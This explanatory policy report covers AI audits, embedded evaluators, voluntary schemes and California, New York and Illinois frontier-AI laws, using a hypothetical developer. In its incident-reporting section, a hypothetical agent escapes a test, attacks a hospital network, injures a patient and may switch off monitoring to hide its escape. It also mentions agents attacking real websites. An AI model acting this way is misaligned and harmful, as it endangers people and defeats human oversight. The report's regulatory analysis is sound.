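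An embedded evaluator works inside the company for an extended period, while an ordinary auditor examines it at intervals. At Larch, an embedded evaluator might notice months before release that nobody had tested the filter in French, or that engineers were already using the unfinished model for their own work. An annual auditor arriving after the release would be too late to prevent the harm, and a compliance auditor might not ask about either point.

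This depends on what the evaluator can see, since working at Larch is of little use to someone who can't read the results of internal tests. Jefferson Public Radio reports that more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter that month asking companies to admit several evaluation groups, give them the same access as the company's own safety staff, and leave them full editorial control over what they write. A company could keep a promise just to host evaluators without meeting any of these conditions, so the pledges mean little to outsiders until a company names its evaluators and publishes the terms of their access.

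California may stop leaving this decision to the companies. Governor Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend in November whether the state should require companies developing the most powerful systems to have embedded evaluators, and whether it should set standards for an adequate audit.

### Standards for management

Most companies that use AI will never receive a visit from CAISI or host an evaluator. They are more likely to encounter one of two general standards for how an organization manages AI.

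NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is free and voluntary, and it divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. To follow it, Larch would decide who is responsible for its model's risks, work out who might use the model and whom it could hurt, test for those harms, and act on the results. The framework doesn't set a minimum for how many dangerous requests a filter must stop. NIST doesn't certify companies against it, so a company that says it follows the framework is usually relying on its own judgment. In July 2024, NIST added a profile for generative AI, which applies the framework to particular risks, such as help with chemical or biological weapons.

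ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organization uses to control its AI work. An accredited private body can audit a company against the standard and issue a certificate. The auditors look for evidence that the company assesses risks, chooses controls, audits itself and corrects problems.

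Larch could hold this certificate and still have its leaky filter. The certification auditor would check for a procedure for choosing tests and records showing that staff followed it, but wouldn't normally send the model dangerous requests in French. The certificate applies only to the management system in the parts of the organization within its stated scope, and doesn't certify that any model is safe.

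A good management system does make Larch more likely to deal with the flaw once somebody finds it. When the biologist reports that the filter fails in French, Larch would have to investigate the cause and correct it, and the next auditor could ask what it had done. One certificate can also serve customers in many countries, but that generality makes it less useful to a regulator that wants to know about one dangerous model.

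### How voluntary schemes acquire legal force

A company that adopts any of these schemes can take on legal obligations, or gain some legal protection, in three ways.

**A statute refers to the scheme.** SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and to describe in them how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practices. Larch could write in its framework that it will maintain an ISO/IEC 42001 management system. No law requires Larch to choose that standard, but California's attorney general could then seek a penalty if Larch didn't maintain the system. The states' deemed-compliance clauses could likewise give legal force to federal guidance on reporting incidents, though the October guidance on runaway agents would be a poor candidate because it leaves reporting to CAISI voluntary.

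**Following a recognized framework can provide a defense.** The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, prohibits certain AI practices, including developing systems with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime. A company can avoid liability for a violation it discovers through internal review if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognized risk management framework. Texas doesn't require companies to adopt the profile, but the defense gives them a reason to. It also rewards companies for looking for their own mistakes, whereas the good-faith defense in the frontier laws may discourage them from looking.

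**Falsely claiming to follow the scheme is deceptive.** The FTC can act against companies that mislead consumers, even if no law required them to make the claim. In 2014 it settled with 12 companies that said they were certified under a voluntary privacy program for data transfers from Europe, although their certifications had lapsed. The same reasoning would apply if Larch advertised an expired ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, or told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls when none had. Ferguson, who helps coordinate federal AI policy as one of the leaders of Clayton's force, also heads the FTC, which could pursue false claims about the accord.

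However, the law on deception deals with what a company says, so a company can protect itself by saying less. It can also leave a voluntary scheme and avoid misleading anyone by announcing that it has left.

### Fast to set up, easy to leave

Voluntary schemes can move much faster than legislation. The accord's signatories agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing, while Illinois gave companies about a year and a half. CAISI and the NSA wrote guidance on runaway agents in the same year that agents attacked real websites during tests. A legislature would have had trouble responding that quickly, and mistakes in a law would be harder to fix than mistakes in guidance.

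One argument for voluntary testing is that the people who understand frontier models mostly work for developers, a few government offices and a small number of testing groups, and learn more when they cooperate. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organizations tend to do the minimum when they are assessed only because the law requires it, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's auditor laws, worries about companies that test their models for show, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Larch gives some support to both views. It did the minimum required by a framework it had written itself, so making the scheme voluntary wouldn't necessarily have made Larch more ambitious.

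The main argument against relying on voluntary schemes is that companies can withdraw their promises when keeping them becomes expensive. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, one of the best-known company frameworks, included a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Under the rewritten policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

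One argument for the change is that a careful company that stops while its rivals continue may lose its influence over how the technology develops without making anyone safer. The new policy also introduced roadmaps for safety work and regular reports on risk, which give outsiders more to examine. But a compliance audit can't hold a company to a promise that the company is free to rewrite. An auditor checking whether Anthropic was keeping to its conditions for pausing would have had to apply a weaker test in March than in January.

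Governments withdraw from voluntary arrangements too. The Biden administration obtained safety commitments from 15 companies in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024, according to the White House (2024). Trump's voluntary review came 17 months after he revoked Biden's mandatory requirement. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes that review as a continuation of the 2023 approach, with more emphasis on cybersecurity. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed it but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled", Newsday reports.

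Companies that make the same promise together have less reason to fear that keeping it will help a rival, which gives the accord an advantage over Anthropic's old pledge. But such coordination also invites antitrust suits, and any of the six signatories can still leave. A statute avoids both problems because it can bind all the competitors at once without requiring them to agree. From 2028, a signatory that dropped its accord auditor would still have to hire one under Illinois law if it was a large frontier developer there.

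## Who may act as an independent auditor, and how reliable are audits?

The companies that signed the White House accord are due to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and Illinois will require large frontier developers to do so every year from 2028. On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed two California laws about auditors. AB 1405 will require many AI auditors to register with the state. SB 813 lets auditors with expertise in assessing risk apply to become independent verification organizations (IVOs). A law firm wrote on Mondaq that California is the first state to regulate who may conduct AI audits, but Illinois had already set some conditions for the auditors in its scheme.

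Neither law requires developers to have audits, although the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* could suggest otherwise. The laws matter when something else leads to an audit, such as another statute, a contract or a company's own choice. While AB 1405 was still a bill, the Senate Judiciary Committee described its registry as a way to identify reliable auditors in case California later made audits compulsory. The state did so for companion chatbots when Newsom signed SB 1119 the next day.

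### Registration under AB 1405

The enacted text of *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) defines a "covered AI audit" as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems for an AI system or model "that are necessary for compliance with state law". From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct such an audit without registering with California's Government Operations Agency.

An early version of AB 1405 covered only audits that a state statute required, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final definition seems wider. SB 53 requires Larch to follow its own framework, so Larch cannot comply with California law without its filter and access list. Anyone who audits those controls would probably have to register, even if Larch hired them voluntarily or to satisfy the White House accord. The biologist who tries the filter in French might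 not have to register, because Larch's framework contains no commitment about French. AB 1405 may therefore cover most compliance audits of frontier developers but exclude many adequacy assessments.

To register, an auditor must give the agency its contact details, any certifications, a list of the California laws under which it conducts audits, and a description of its services. It must also supply its standard operating procedure, including the standards it applies and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. Registration comes with rules of conduct, but the statute doesn't require the agency to check whether an auditor's methods work, and the agency's website must state that registration isn't an endorsement.

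The code of conduct contains these rules on independence and competence:

- An auditor can't accept work if it has a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as such an interest by itself.
- It can't audit its own work, such as a control that it designed for the company.
- Its staff can't seek or negotiate a job with the company while they are working on the audit.
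- It can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
- The team must have the knowledge and skills that the audit requires.

An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. Under the enacted version, someone who finishes auditing Larch in March can join Larch in April, as long as the two sides didn't discuss the job during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work there has a reason to be lenient.

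The auditor's report must give the scope of the audit, the results and the evidence for them. Where appropriate, it must suggest ways to fix each deficiency. It must also state whether the company followed its own safety protocols and what the auditor could not assess. The last requirement is useful because if Larch refused to show the auditor its records of who had copied the weights, the auditor would have to record the refusal.

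But the report goes to Larch, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. The auditor must keep the report and the supporting evidence for at least ten years, which could help investigators after an accident but wouldn't warn anyone beforehand.

People can report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. The agency may investigate, and it can remove an auditor from the registry or refer the case to the attorney general. The statute sets no fines of its own. Accountants with a California license instead satisfy the rules on independence and reports by following their own professional standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them. This should make it easier for accounting firms to enter the field. They are used to checking whether a company's controls operate as described, which is much of what a compliance audit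 involves, but they would need other specialists to test a biology filter.

### Independent verification organizations under SB 813

The Government Operations Agency also designates IVOs. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to consider whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks and identify suitable metrics and methods for doing so. The agency must also consider whether the applicant has access to enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is free of control by the companies it assesses. An IVO can accept payment from those companies at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

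The table below lists the main differences between the two laws. The deadlines in its last row come from California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on September 18.

| | AB 1405 | SB 813 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Status | Registered AI auditor | Designated IVO |
| Who needs it | Anyone who offers, sells or conducts a covered AI audit, from January 1, 2029 | Nobody, but auditors may apply |
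| What an applicant must show | Its identity, services, standards and procedures | Expertise in assessing risk, technical staff and independence |
| What it later reports to the state | Material changes to its public information, within 90 days | Its methods, and changes in its governance and funding, every year |
| Agency's deadline in the statute | January 1, 2029, to open the registry | January 1, 2028, to publish the criteria |
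| Agency's deadline under the order | December 1, 2027 | May 1, 2027 |

The order speeds up the agency's work but doesn't change when auditors must be registered. If the agency meets its new deadline, auditors will have 13 months to register before the ban on unregistered audits begins.

Expertise in assessing risk is the most promising criterion for IVOs, because an assessor who has it may think to test Larch's filter in French. But Larch doesn't have to hire an IVO, and SB 813 doesn't require it to act on an IVO's findings. An earlier version of the bill, which the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analyzed, defined a "covered audit" to include assessments against an "advanced safety standard". The enacted definition mentions only compliance with state law, so it's unclear how much weight the law gives to an IVO's opinion that a safeguard is too weak.

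SB 813 may give developers an advantage in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The Mondaq article calls the exact meaning unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

The clause refers to having an audit, not to passing one. Suppose someone used Larch's model, in French, to help make a weapon, and the victims sued. Larch could present its audit as evidence that it took care, while the victims could use the same audit to show that Larch never paid anyone to test a language other than English. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the L.A. Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026).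 OpenAI can't yet point to an audit under SB 813 in its defense, because the law takes effect in January 2027 and the agency still has to identify the standards.

Under another provision, the agency must avoid duplicate work where practicable by accepting reports that satisfy similar requirements elsewhere. Mondaq's article describes this as a significant saving for organizations that already have audits under the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001, though someone would still have to check for gaps. Developers may save little, because the provision covers reports used "for purposes of this section", and that section deals with designating IVOs and places no duties on developers. The provision will probably help auditors who apply for IVO status more than the companies they audit.

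### Where the idea of licensed private verifiers came from

The idea behind IVOs owes much to *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) by Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar. They doubted that governments could write detailed technical rules fast enough to keep up with AI, and they didn't think companies should regulate themselves. They proposed that governments set the results they want, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every company in the industry would have to hire one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and a government could withdraw the license of any regulator whose clients kept missing the target.

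A government might decide that no model may give an untrained person substantial help with making a biological weapon. Larch would then choose a licensed regulator, which would decide how to test the filter. If the regulator tested only in English and someone discovered the gap, it could lose its license.

Companies might choose the most lenient regulator. Clark and Hadfield rely on government oversight to prevent this. Such oversight works best when failures are frequent enough to count. A government can compare accident rates among self-driving cars, but catastrophes from frontier models should be very rare, so a lax regulator could have a clean record for years. The government would therefore need to test some of the regulator's clients itself.

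Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for IVOs, brought a version of this idea to California in a bill, SB 813. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the bill's source, and ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* calls it the sponsor. Early versions of the bill offered developers some protection in lawsuits if a designated private body had certified them. That would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for a lenient certifier, whose approval they could then use in court against people their products had hurt.

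A later version would have created a state commission. According to EIN Presswire's *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*, its members, public officials and experts from industry and universities, would have written voluntary safety standards, and auditors registered under AB 1405 would have checked systems against them. Instead of a commission, the enacted law has working groups that help the agency identify standards. These groups include engineers from competing AI companies, as well as safety experts.

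SB 813 therefore lacks two essential parts of a regulatory market: results that the government requires, and a duty to hire someone to verify them. The FRONTIER Act would require only the largest developers to hire a licensed IVO.

### Auditors who hope to be invited back

Larch would choose and pay its auditor under both California laws and Illinois's. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. She wondered what they were leaving out to keep their access and contracts.

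Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, made a similar point at a California Senate hearing in October. He said auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. An evaluator can please a company without falsifying a finding, for example by skipping a test that is likely to embarrass it. Saurous's remark isn't evidence that METR or anyone else has falsified one.

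This pressure may be worse in AI than in financial auditing. A public company that dismisses its accountants has to hire new ones, and investors may ask why it switched. Until 2028, no state will require a frontier developer to replace an evaluator it dismisses.

California's independence rules do little about an auditor's interest in being rehired. An auditor who expects to lose next year's contract after an unfavorable report has much the same incentive as one whose fee depends on the result, even if nothing in this year's contract says so.

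Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compared AI auditing to the bond-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. She told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should pay into a common pool that funds evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. She also wants evaluators to share their work so others can judge its quality.

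### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

The best test of this idea comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required certain polluting factories to submit yearly environmental audits by private firms that the factories chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on 473 factories, run with the state's pollution regulator. About half of the factories were randomly assigned to a different audit system, and the rest stayed in the old one.

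Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit. A separate team repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

The old system was largely corrupt. Its auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit, whatever the true level. They reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit.

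The plants under the new system also polluted less. Their emissions fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much pollution varied among plants, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. This is probably the most important result for regulators, since more honest reports would be of little use if plants kept polluting as much as before. The reduction depended on a regulator that could punish the worst offenders once it learned who they were.

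The experiment tested all the changes together, so it doesn't show how much random assignment or central payment would have achieved alone. If nobody had rechecked their work, auditors assigned and paid by the state might still have written false reports to save time.

### Assigning auditors in California

Newsom's September order asked for recommendations on four possible changes to state law. The first would require large frontier developers to have IVOs working in their offices. The second would require independent verification of the frameworks and risk assessments that SB 53 makes companies produce. The third would require a "kill switch" that can shut a frontier model down, and would have an IVO repeatedly verify that it works. The fourth would make companies report more incidents in which they lose control of a model.

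Four outside experts advised the agency: Hadfield, Rob Reich of Stanford University, and the former White House officials Jason Goldman and Alondra Nelson, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). Newsom released the resulting 85-page plan in Washington on November 18.

CalMatters reports that the plan recommends licensing IVOs, with the power to revoke the licenses of any that aren't independent or expert enough. The plan also recommends that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors, so that AI companies no longer hire their own. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set minimum standards for all AI companies and require independent testing and verification during training, development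 and deployment.

These proposals would supply much of what SB 813 lacks. They also differ from one of the ideas in Newsom's order, to verify companies' documents under standards that an IVO considered adequate. If the state set minimum standards, it would be harder for a company to find an IVO with low standards. The state would also have to decide how good a biology filter has to be, which legislators have so far avoided doing.

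The plan would also shorten California's deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and let the state order an emergency shutdown. None of this is law, but Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January. Legislators can introduce bills starting December 7.

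The Gujarat results support the proposal to assign auditors, but some parts of the experiment would be easier to copy than others. A second auditor could recount the names on Larch's access list or repeat the 500 biology questions, and the state could penalize the first auditor for getting the answer wrong. Penalizing an assessor for judging that a filter was strong enough would be harder, because no measurement comparable to a pollution reading could show whether the judgment was correct. Random assignment would still prevent Larch from hiring the most agreeable assessor.

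AI audits also pose a greater security risk than smoke inspections, because an evaluator may need access to unreleased models and confidential tests that a rival or hostile government would want. Developers could reasonably object to admitting whichever auditor the state chose. Licensing could partly address this objection, since SB 813 already directs the agency to consider cybersecurity lapses when deciding whether to end an IVO's designation.

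### New York City's audits of hiring software

Assigning auditors at random can't help if companies decide they don't need an audit. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, suggests how often this may happen. It applies to employers that use software to replace or substantially assist human judgment in hiring or promotion. These employers must have an independent auditor check the software for bias each year, and they must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that the company uses the software.

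The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 50 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the women's rate is 0.6 times the men's. The law sets no minimum for this ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the software, although the result might help someone suing for discrimination.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for these disclosures. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, because an employer can decide that its software only assists its recruiters a little and so falls outside the law. Outsiders can't easily check that decision. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" when a missing audit could mean either that an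 employer is ignoring the law or that the law doesn't apply to it.

Nearly all of the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in discrimination cases. Most of the software may have been fair, but employers with worse results had an incentive to conclude that the law didn't apply to them, so the published results may be better than the results overall.

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners about the same law. The interviewees said it was difficult to get data from employers and software companies, and they disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The city's independence rules excluded auditors who had helped develop the software or had a financial interest in the employer, but they didn't settle what an auditor needed to know or do. California's registry could reduce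 the confusion by showing which standards each auditor uses, but the auditors it lists will still use different standards.

The city's enforcement was weak as well. The Office of the New York State Comptroller (2025), in *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, found that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of noncompliance, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints, but job applicants are unlikely to complain if they don't know that software rejected them. And when the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% didn't reach the right place.

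Frontier laws should avoid some of these problems. Larch can't easily deny that it used more than 10^26 operations or had $600 million in revenue, and so few companies exceed both thresholds that a missing Illinois audit report would be easy to notice. But Larch can still choose what goes into its framework, much as a New York employer can choose how to describe its software. The comptroller's findings also show the value of checking the regulator, because the department's own figures suggested near-perfect compliance.

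### Whether there are enough competent auditors

Some industry groups think audit requirements have come too early. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft, SAP and Workday, called New York City's requirement for independent audits unworkable, according to the New York Times article *A Hiring Law Blazes a Path for A.I. Regulation* (Lohr, 2023). The alliance argued that the field was so new that it lacked standards and professional bodies to oversee auditors.

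The California Chamber of Commerce made much the same objection to an earlier version of AB 1405. Its representative told legislators that the bill was "premature" and that a registry without clear standards would encourage poor audits and breed distrust, according to Citizen Portal. New York's experience gives this objection some support. AB 1405 doesn't fully resolve it, because the law requires auditors to follow widely recognized standards only to the extent that appropriate ones are available. If none exist for testing a biology filter, each auditor can use its own method.

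One reply is that an auditing profession is unlikely to develop before anyone has to pay for audits. Lohr found that New York's law was already drawing law firms, consultants and start-ups into the business. At the hearing on AB 1405, the head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supported the bill, compared AI auditors to the accountants whose work lets people trust financial statements. SB 813's working groups could also produce some of the missing standards before the ban on unregistered audits begins in 2029.

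The industry's objection is much weaker for compliance audits than for adequacy assessments. An auditor doesn't need a mature science of AI safety to count the names on Larch's access list. A legislature could reasonably require compliance audits now and add adequacy assessments as methods improve, but the hole in Larch's filter would go undetected until then.

Nobody has an official count of the firms that could carry out adequacy assessments of frontier developers. AB 1405's registry won't provide one, because an auditor can register without proving its ability. The list of designated IVOs will be more informative, but the agency doesn't have to publish even the criteria until May 2027. Existing groups also tend to specialize. Of two nonprofits, METR has concentrated on how well models complete long tasks on their own, and SecureBio on biological risks. In their guidelines, Matt O'Shaughnessy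 and his colleagues at the Center for Democracy and Technology warn that an evaluation may require experts in fields as different as cybersecurity, mental health and privacy, Jefferson Public Radio reports. They also want audits to examine the incentives inside a company, which takes different skills.

The number of audits could grow quickly. Illinois's law will probably apply to a small group of very large companies, but California's chatbot law also covers much smaller ones. Many chatbot audits should be fairly simple, so new audit firms could gain experience and income from them without learning how to assess a frontier model.

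A shortage of specialists would also weaken the state's control over them. If only two firms could assess Larch's biology filter, California could assign one at random and pay it from a central fund, so that Larch couldn't influence the choice. But the state would hesitate to revoke the license of a firm that did poor work, because that would leave only one firm to assess every developer.

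## Where do the requirements duplicate or contradict each other?

The enacted rules for frontier developers contain plenty of duplication and several stricter versions of the same rule, but apparently no contradictions. Two rules duplicate each other if a company has to do the same thing twice, such as sending one report to two offices. If one rule is a stricter version of another, a company that obeys the stricter rule obeys both. Rules contradict each other only if obeying one means breaking another.

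Two events at Larch show how this works. Larch still has revenue of $600 million and operates its models in California, New York and Illinois.

### A model escapes on a Monday

At 9:00 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, Larch's engineers learn that an AI agent running on an unreleased model has escaped from a test and broken into a hospital's network. They try to shut it down and fail.

If the agent only copied files, Larch probably doesn't have to report the incident to any of the three states under their frontier laws. All three define a critical safety incident the same way, and loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) calls this a high bar and reports that advocates of tighter regulation want to lower it so that companies must report attacks like those OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents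 carried out in 2026.

The rule on deceptive models might still apply if the agent switched off Larch's monitoring to hide its escape, though people could disagree about whether the test was designed to provoke such deception.

Now suppose the agent also shut down the hospital's drug pumps and injured a patient, that other patients are still in danger, and that Larch knows all this at 9:00. It has these deadlines:

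| Deadline | Who must receive the report | What starts the clock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tuesday, March 2, 9:00 a.m. | An appropriate authority, such as the police (all three states) | Discovering that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| Thursday, March 4, 9:00 a.m. | New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it |
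| Thursday, March 4, 9:00 a.m. | Illinois's emergency management agency and its attorney general | Learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred |
| Tuesday, March 16 | California's Office of Emergency Services | Discovering the incident |

Meeting the stricter of the ordinary deadlines also satisfies the looser one. If Larch reports to everyone by Thursday morning, it will be 12 days early in California. If California adopts the 48-hour deadline in Governor Newsom's plan, Larch could report to everyone by Wednesday morning instead.

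The two states' deadlines start at slightly different points. The New York State Senate's text counts 72 hours from a determination "or" from a reasonable belief, so Larch might claim that its time began only when its managers formally reached a conclusion. Illinois counts only from the reasonable belief, so a company that follows Illinois's rule doesn't need to resolve the ambiguity in New York's.

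The reporting period can also start well after the escape. If Larch didn't learn about the injured patient until 3:00 p.m. on Wednesday, it would have no reportable loss of control until then, and its deadline in New York and Illinois would be 3:00 p.m. on Saturday. This gives companies a reason to delay asking whether anyone was hurt.

The 24-hour rule has a similar weakness, because it applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident. If the agent controlled the pumps but had not yet hurt anyone, Larch would presumably call the hospital, but the rule would probably not require it to warn the authorities unless the agent had also deceived Larch in the way the statutes describe.

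### The same page, sent four times

The ordinary incident reports are duplicates. Each state requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short, plain description. Larch can write one page for all three states, but it has to send it to four offices, two of them in Illinois. New York's and Illinois's duties apply in addition to those under other laws, and all three states accept only federal rules as substitutes for their own, so a report to California doesn't count in New York. If Larch also followed the voluntary federal guidance on runaway agents, it would send two more copies, to CAISI and the National Security Agency.

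Larch's routine filings overlap too. It normally sends each of the three states a summary of its internal-use risk assessments every three months, or 12 filings a year. New York and Illinois also require a disclosure statement that lists Larch's offices and contacts and, if it is privately held, everyone who owns at least 5% of it. Larch must renew the statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. It must also pay a share of both states' administrative costs. Illinois bars its local governments from regulating frontier models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so Larch won't have to file anything with Chicago.

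This is tedious work but not very expensive for a company of Larch's size. The security risk may matter more. A report could reveal the weakness that let the agent escape before Larch has fixed it, and a summary of internal risks could reveal what an unreleased model can do. Every office that holds a copy is another target for thieves. If each of four offices independently had a 2% chance of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach would be nearly 8%.

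The states exempt these documents from public records laws and require their offices to restrict who can read the internal-risk summaries. But officials in California and Illinois may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government if they "strongly consider" the risks. New York's office may pass them to other government bodies at its discretion. Larch can protect itself by writing very little, since the statutes require only a short statement, but a vague report is less useful to an official trying to prevent another escape.

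### One audit for four purposes

In March 2028, Larch hires a firm to conduct its first Illinois audit. By then it has joined the White House accord and also wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. No California statute requires Larch to have an audit, but it must describe its use of outside assessors there, and an audit might help it in a lawsuit. Larch asks whether one report can serve all four purposes.

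| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | White House accord | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Has Larch substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and release reports? | Are the controls that state law makes necessary in place, and did Larch follow its own safety protocols? | Are the controls working as intended? | Does the management system meet the standard? |
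| Who may do the audit | A competent firm with experience of using frontier safety experts and no financial interest in Larch, or Larch in it | From 2029, a registered auditor with no interest likely to impair its independence | An independent external auditor or evaluator | An accredited certification body |
| Access | Everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents | The report must state what the auditor couldn't assess | Left to Larch and its auditor | Evidence about the parts of Larch within the certificate's scope |
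| Who sees the result | The public and two state offices, after redaction | Larch | A committee of Larch's board | Larch, which can show others the certificate |

One visit could produce most of the evidence, but the auditor would need to reach several separate conclusions. The access list and the records of which managers can delay a release are relevant to all four questions. The filter's 97% score on the English list shows that Larch kept its promise, which matters in Illinois and California. Under a broad reading of the accord, the auditor should also test whether the filter works in French. The ISO auditor would ask about procedures that Illinois law doesn't mention, such as how Larch audits itself.

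Neither state's rules on auditors are stricter in every respect. Illinois requires auditors to have experience employing or contracting with frontier safety experts, while California requires only the knowledge and skills that the particular audit needs. California bars from the audit team anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at Larch in the previous 12 months, and Illinois has no such rule. A firm can satisfy both states, and would then almost certainly count as independent under the accord, but it would still need accreditation to issue the certificate. If few frontier safety specialists are accredited, Larch will need two firms.

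California's ban on unregistered auditors begins on January 1, 2029, so an unregistered firm can conduct an audit in 2028. If the audit ran into 2029, the firm would probably have to register before continuing.

Illinois has the strongest rule on access, and Larch could use it for everyone. The rules on publication are harder to reconcile. According to Business Standard, auditors under the accord report to a committee of the company's board. Larch could publish that report, but its directors might prefer to keep some of the findings private. Suppose the auditor discovers that the filter fails in French. Larch could have the auditor put this in a separate report to the board, and publish an Illinois report that truthfully says Larch kept all its promises. Both reports would draw on the same evidence, but outsiders wouldn't learn about the most important finding.

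Only Illinois requires the audit, but publishing the report also creates legal risk in California and New York, because their attorneys general can read it. Larch uses the same framework in all three states, so a broken promise that the audit reveals could violate all three laws. The maximum penalties for a first violation add up to $3 million. For a later violation, they add up to $7 million, because the maximum rises to $3 million each in New York and Illinois.

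### Looking for a true contradiction

Two rules contradict each other when one requires something that the other forbids. The frontier rules mostly require companies to write, send or publish things and forbid very little, so contradictions are unlikely.

Some requirements seem contradictory but can both be met, because one only permits what the other forbids. Illinois lets Larch redact the audit report it gives officials. Under the California plan released in November, licensed verifiers would have to give state regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. If California adopted the plan, Larch could comply with both laws, because Illinois doesn't require redaction.

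The ISO certificate comes closer to a contradiction. As Mondaq explains, an audit report under AB 1405 has to include remedies for the deficiencies the auditor finds. But ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international standard for bodies that certify management systems, tells auditors not to suggest solutions, so that they don't judge their own advice. Larch can satisfy both rules with two reports, though probably not with one. Since the certificate is voluntary, Larch could also give it up without breaking any law.

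Federal secrecy could cause a more serious problem. Larch's release report must summarize the results of its catastrophic risk assessments, and some of those results might be classified if a national security agency had helped with the testing. All three states avoid a contradiction here by letting Larch redact published documents to comply with federal law, but their sections on incident reports contain no such clause. Larch could probably describe an incident without classified details, but if it couldn't, it might have to disobey either a state or the federal government.

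Lawyers describe the state AI laws differently. Levi and colleagues write of an "emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three frontier laws as sharing one core template. Both are partly right, because Larch has to deal with three sets of officials but can deal with them in much the same way. That could change if the states amend their laws separately.

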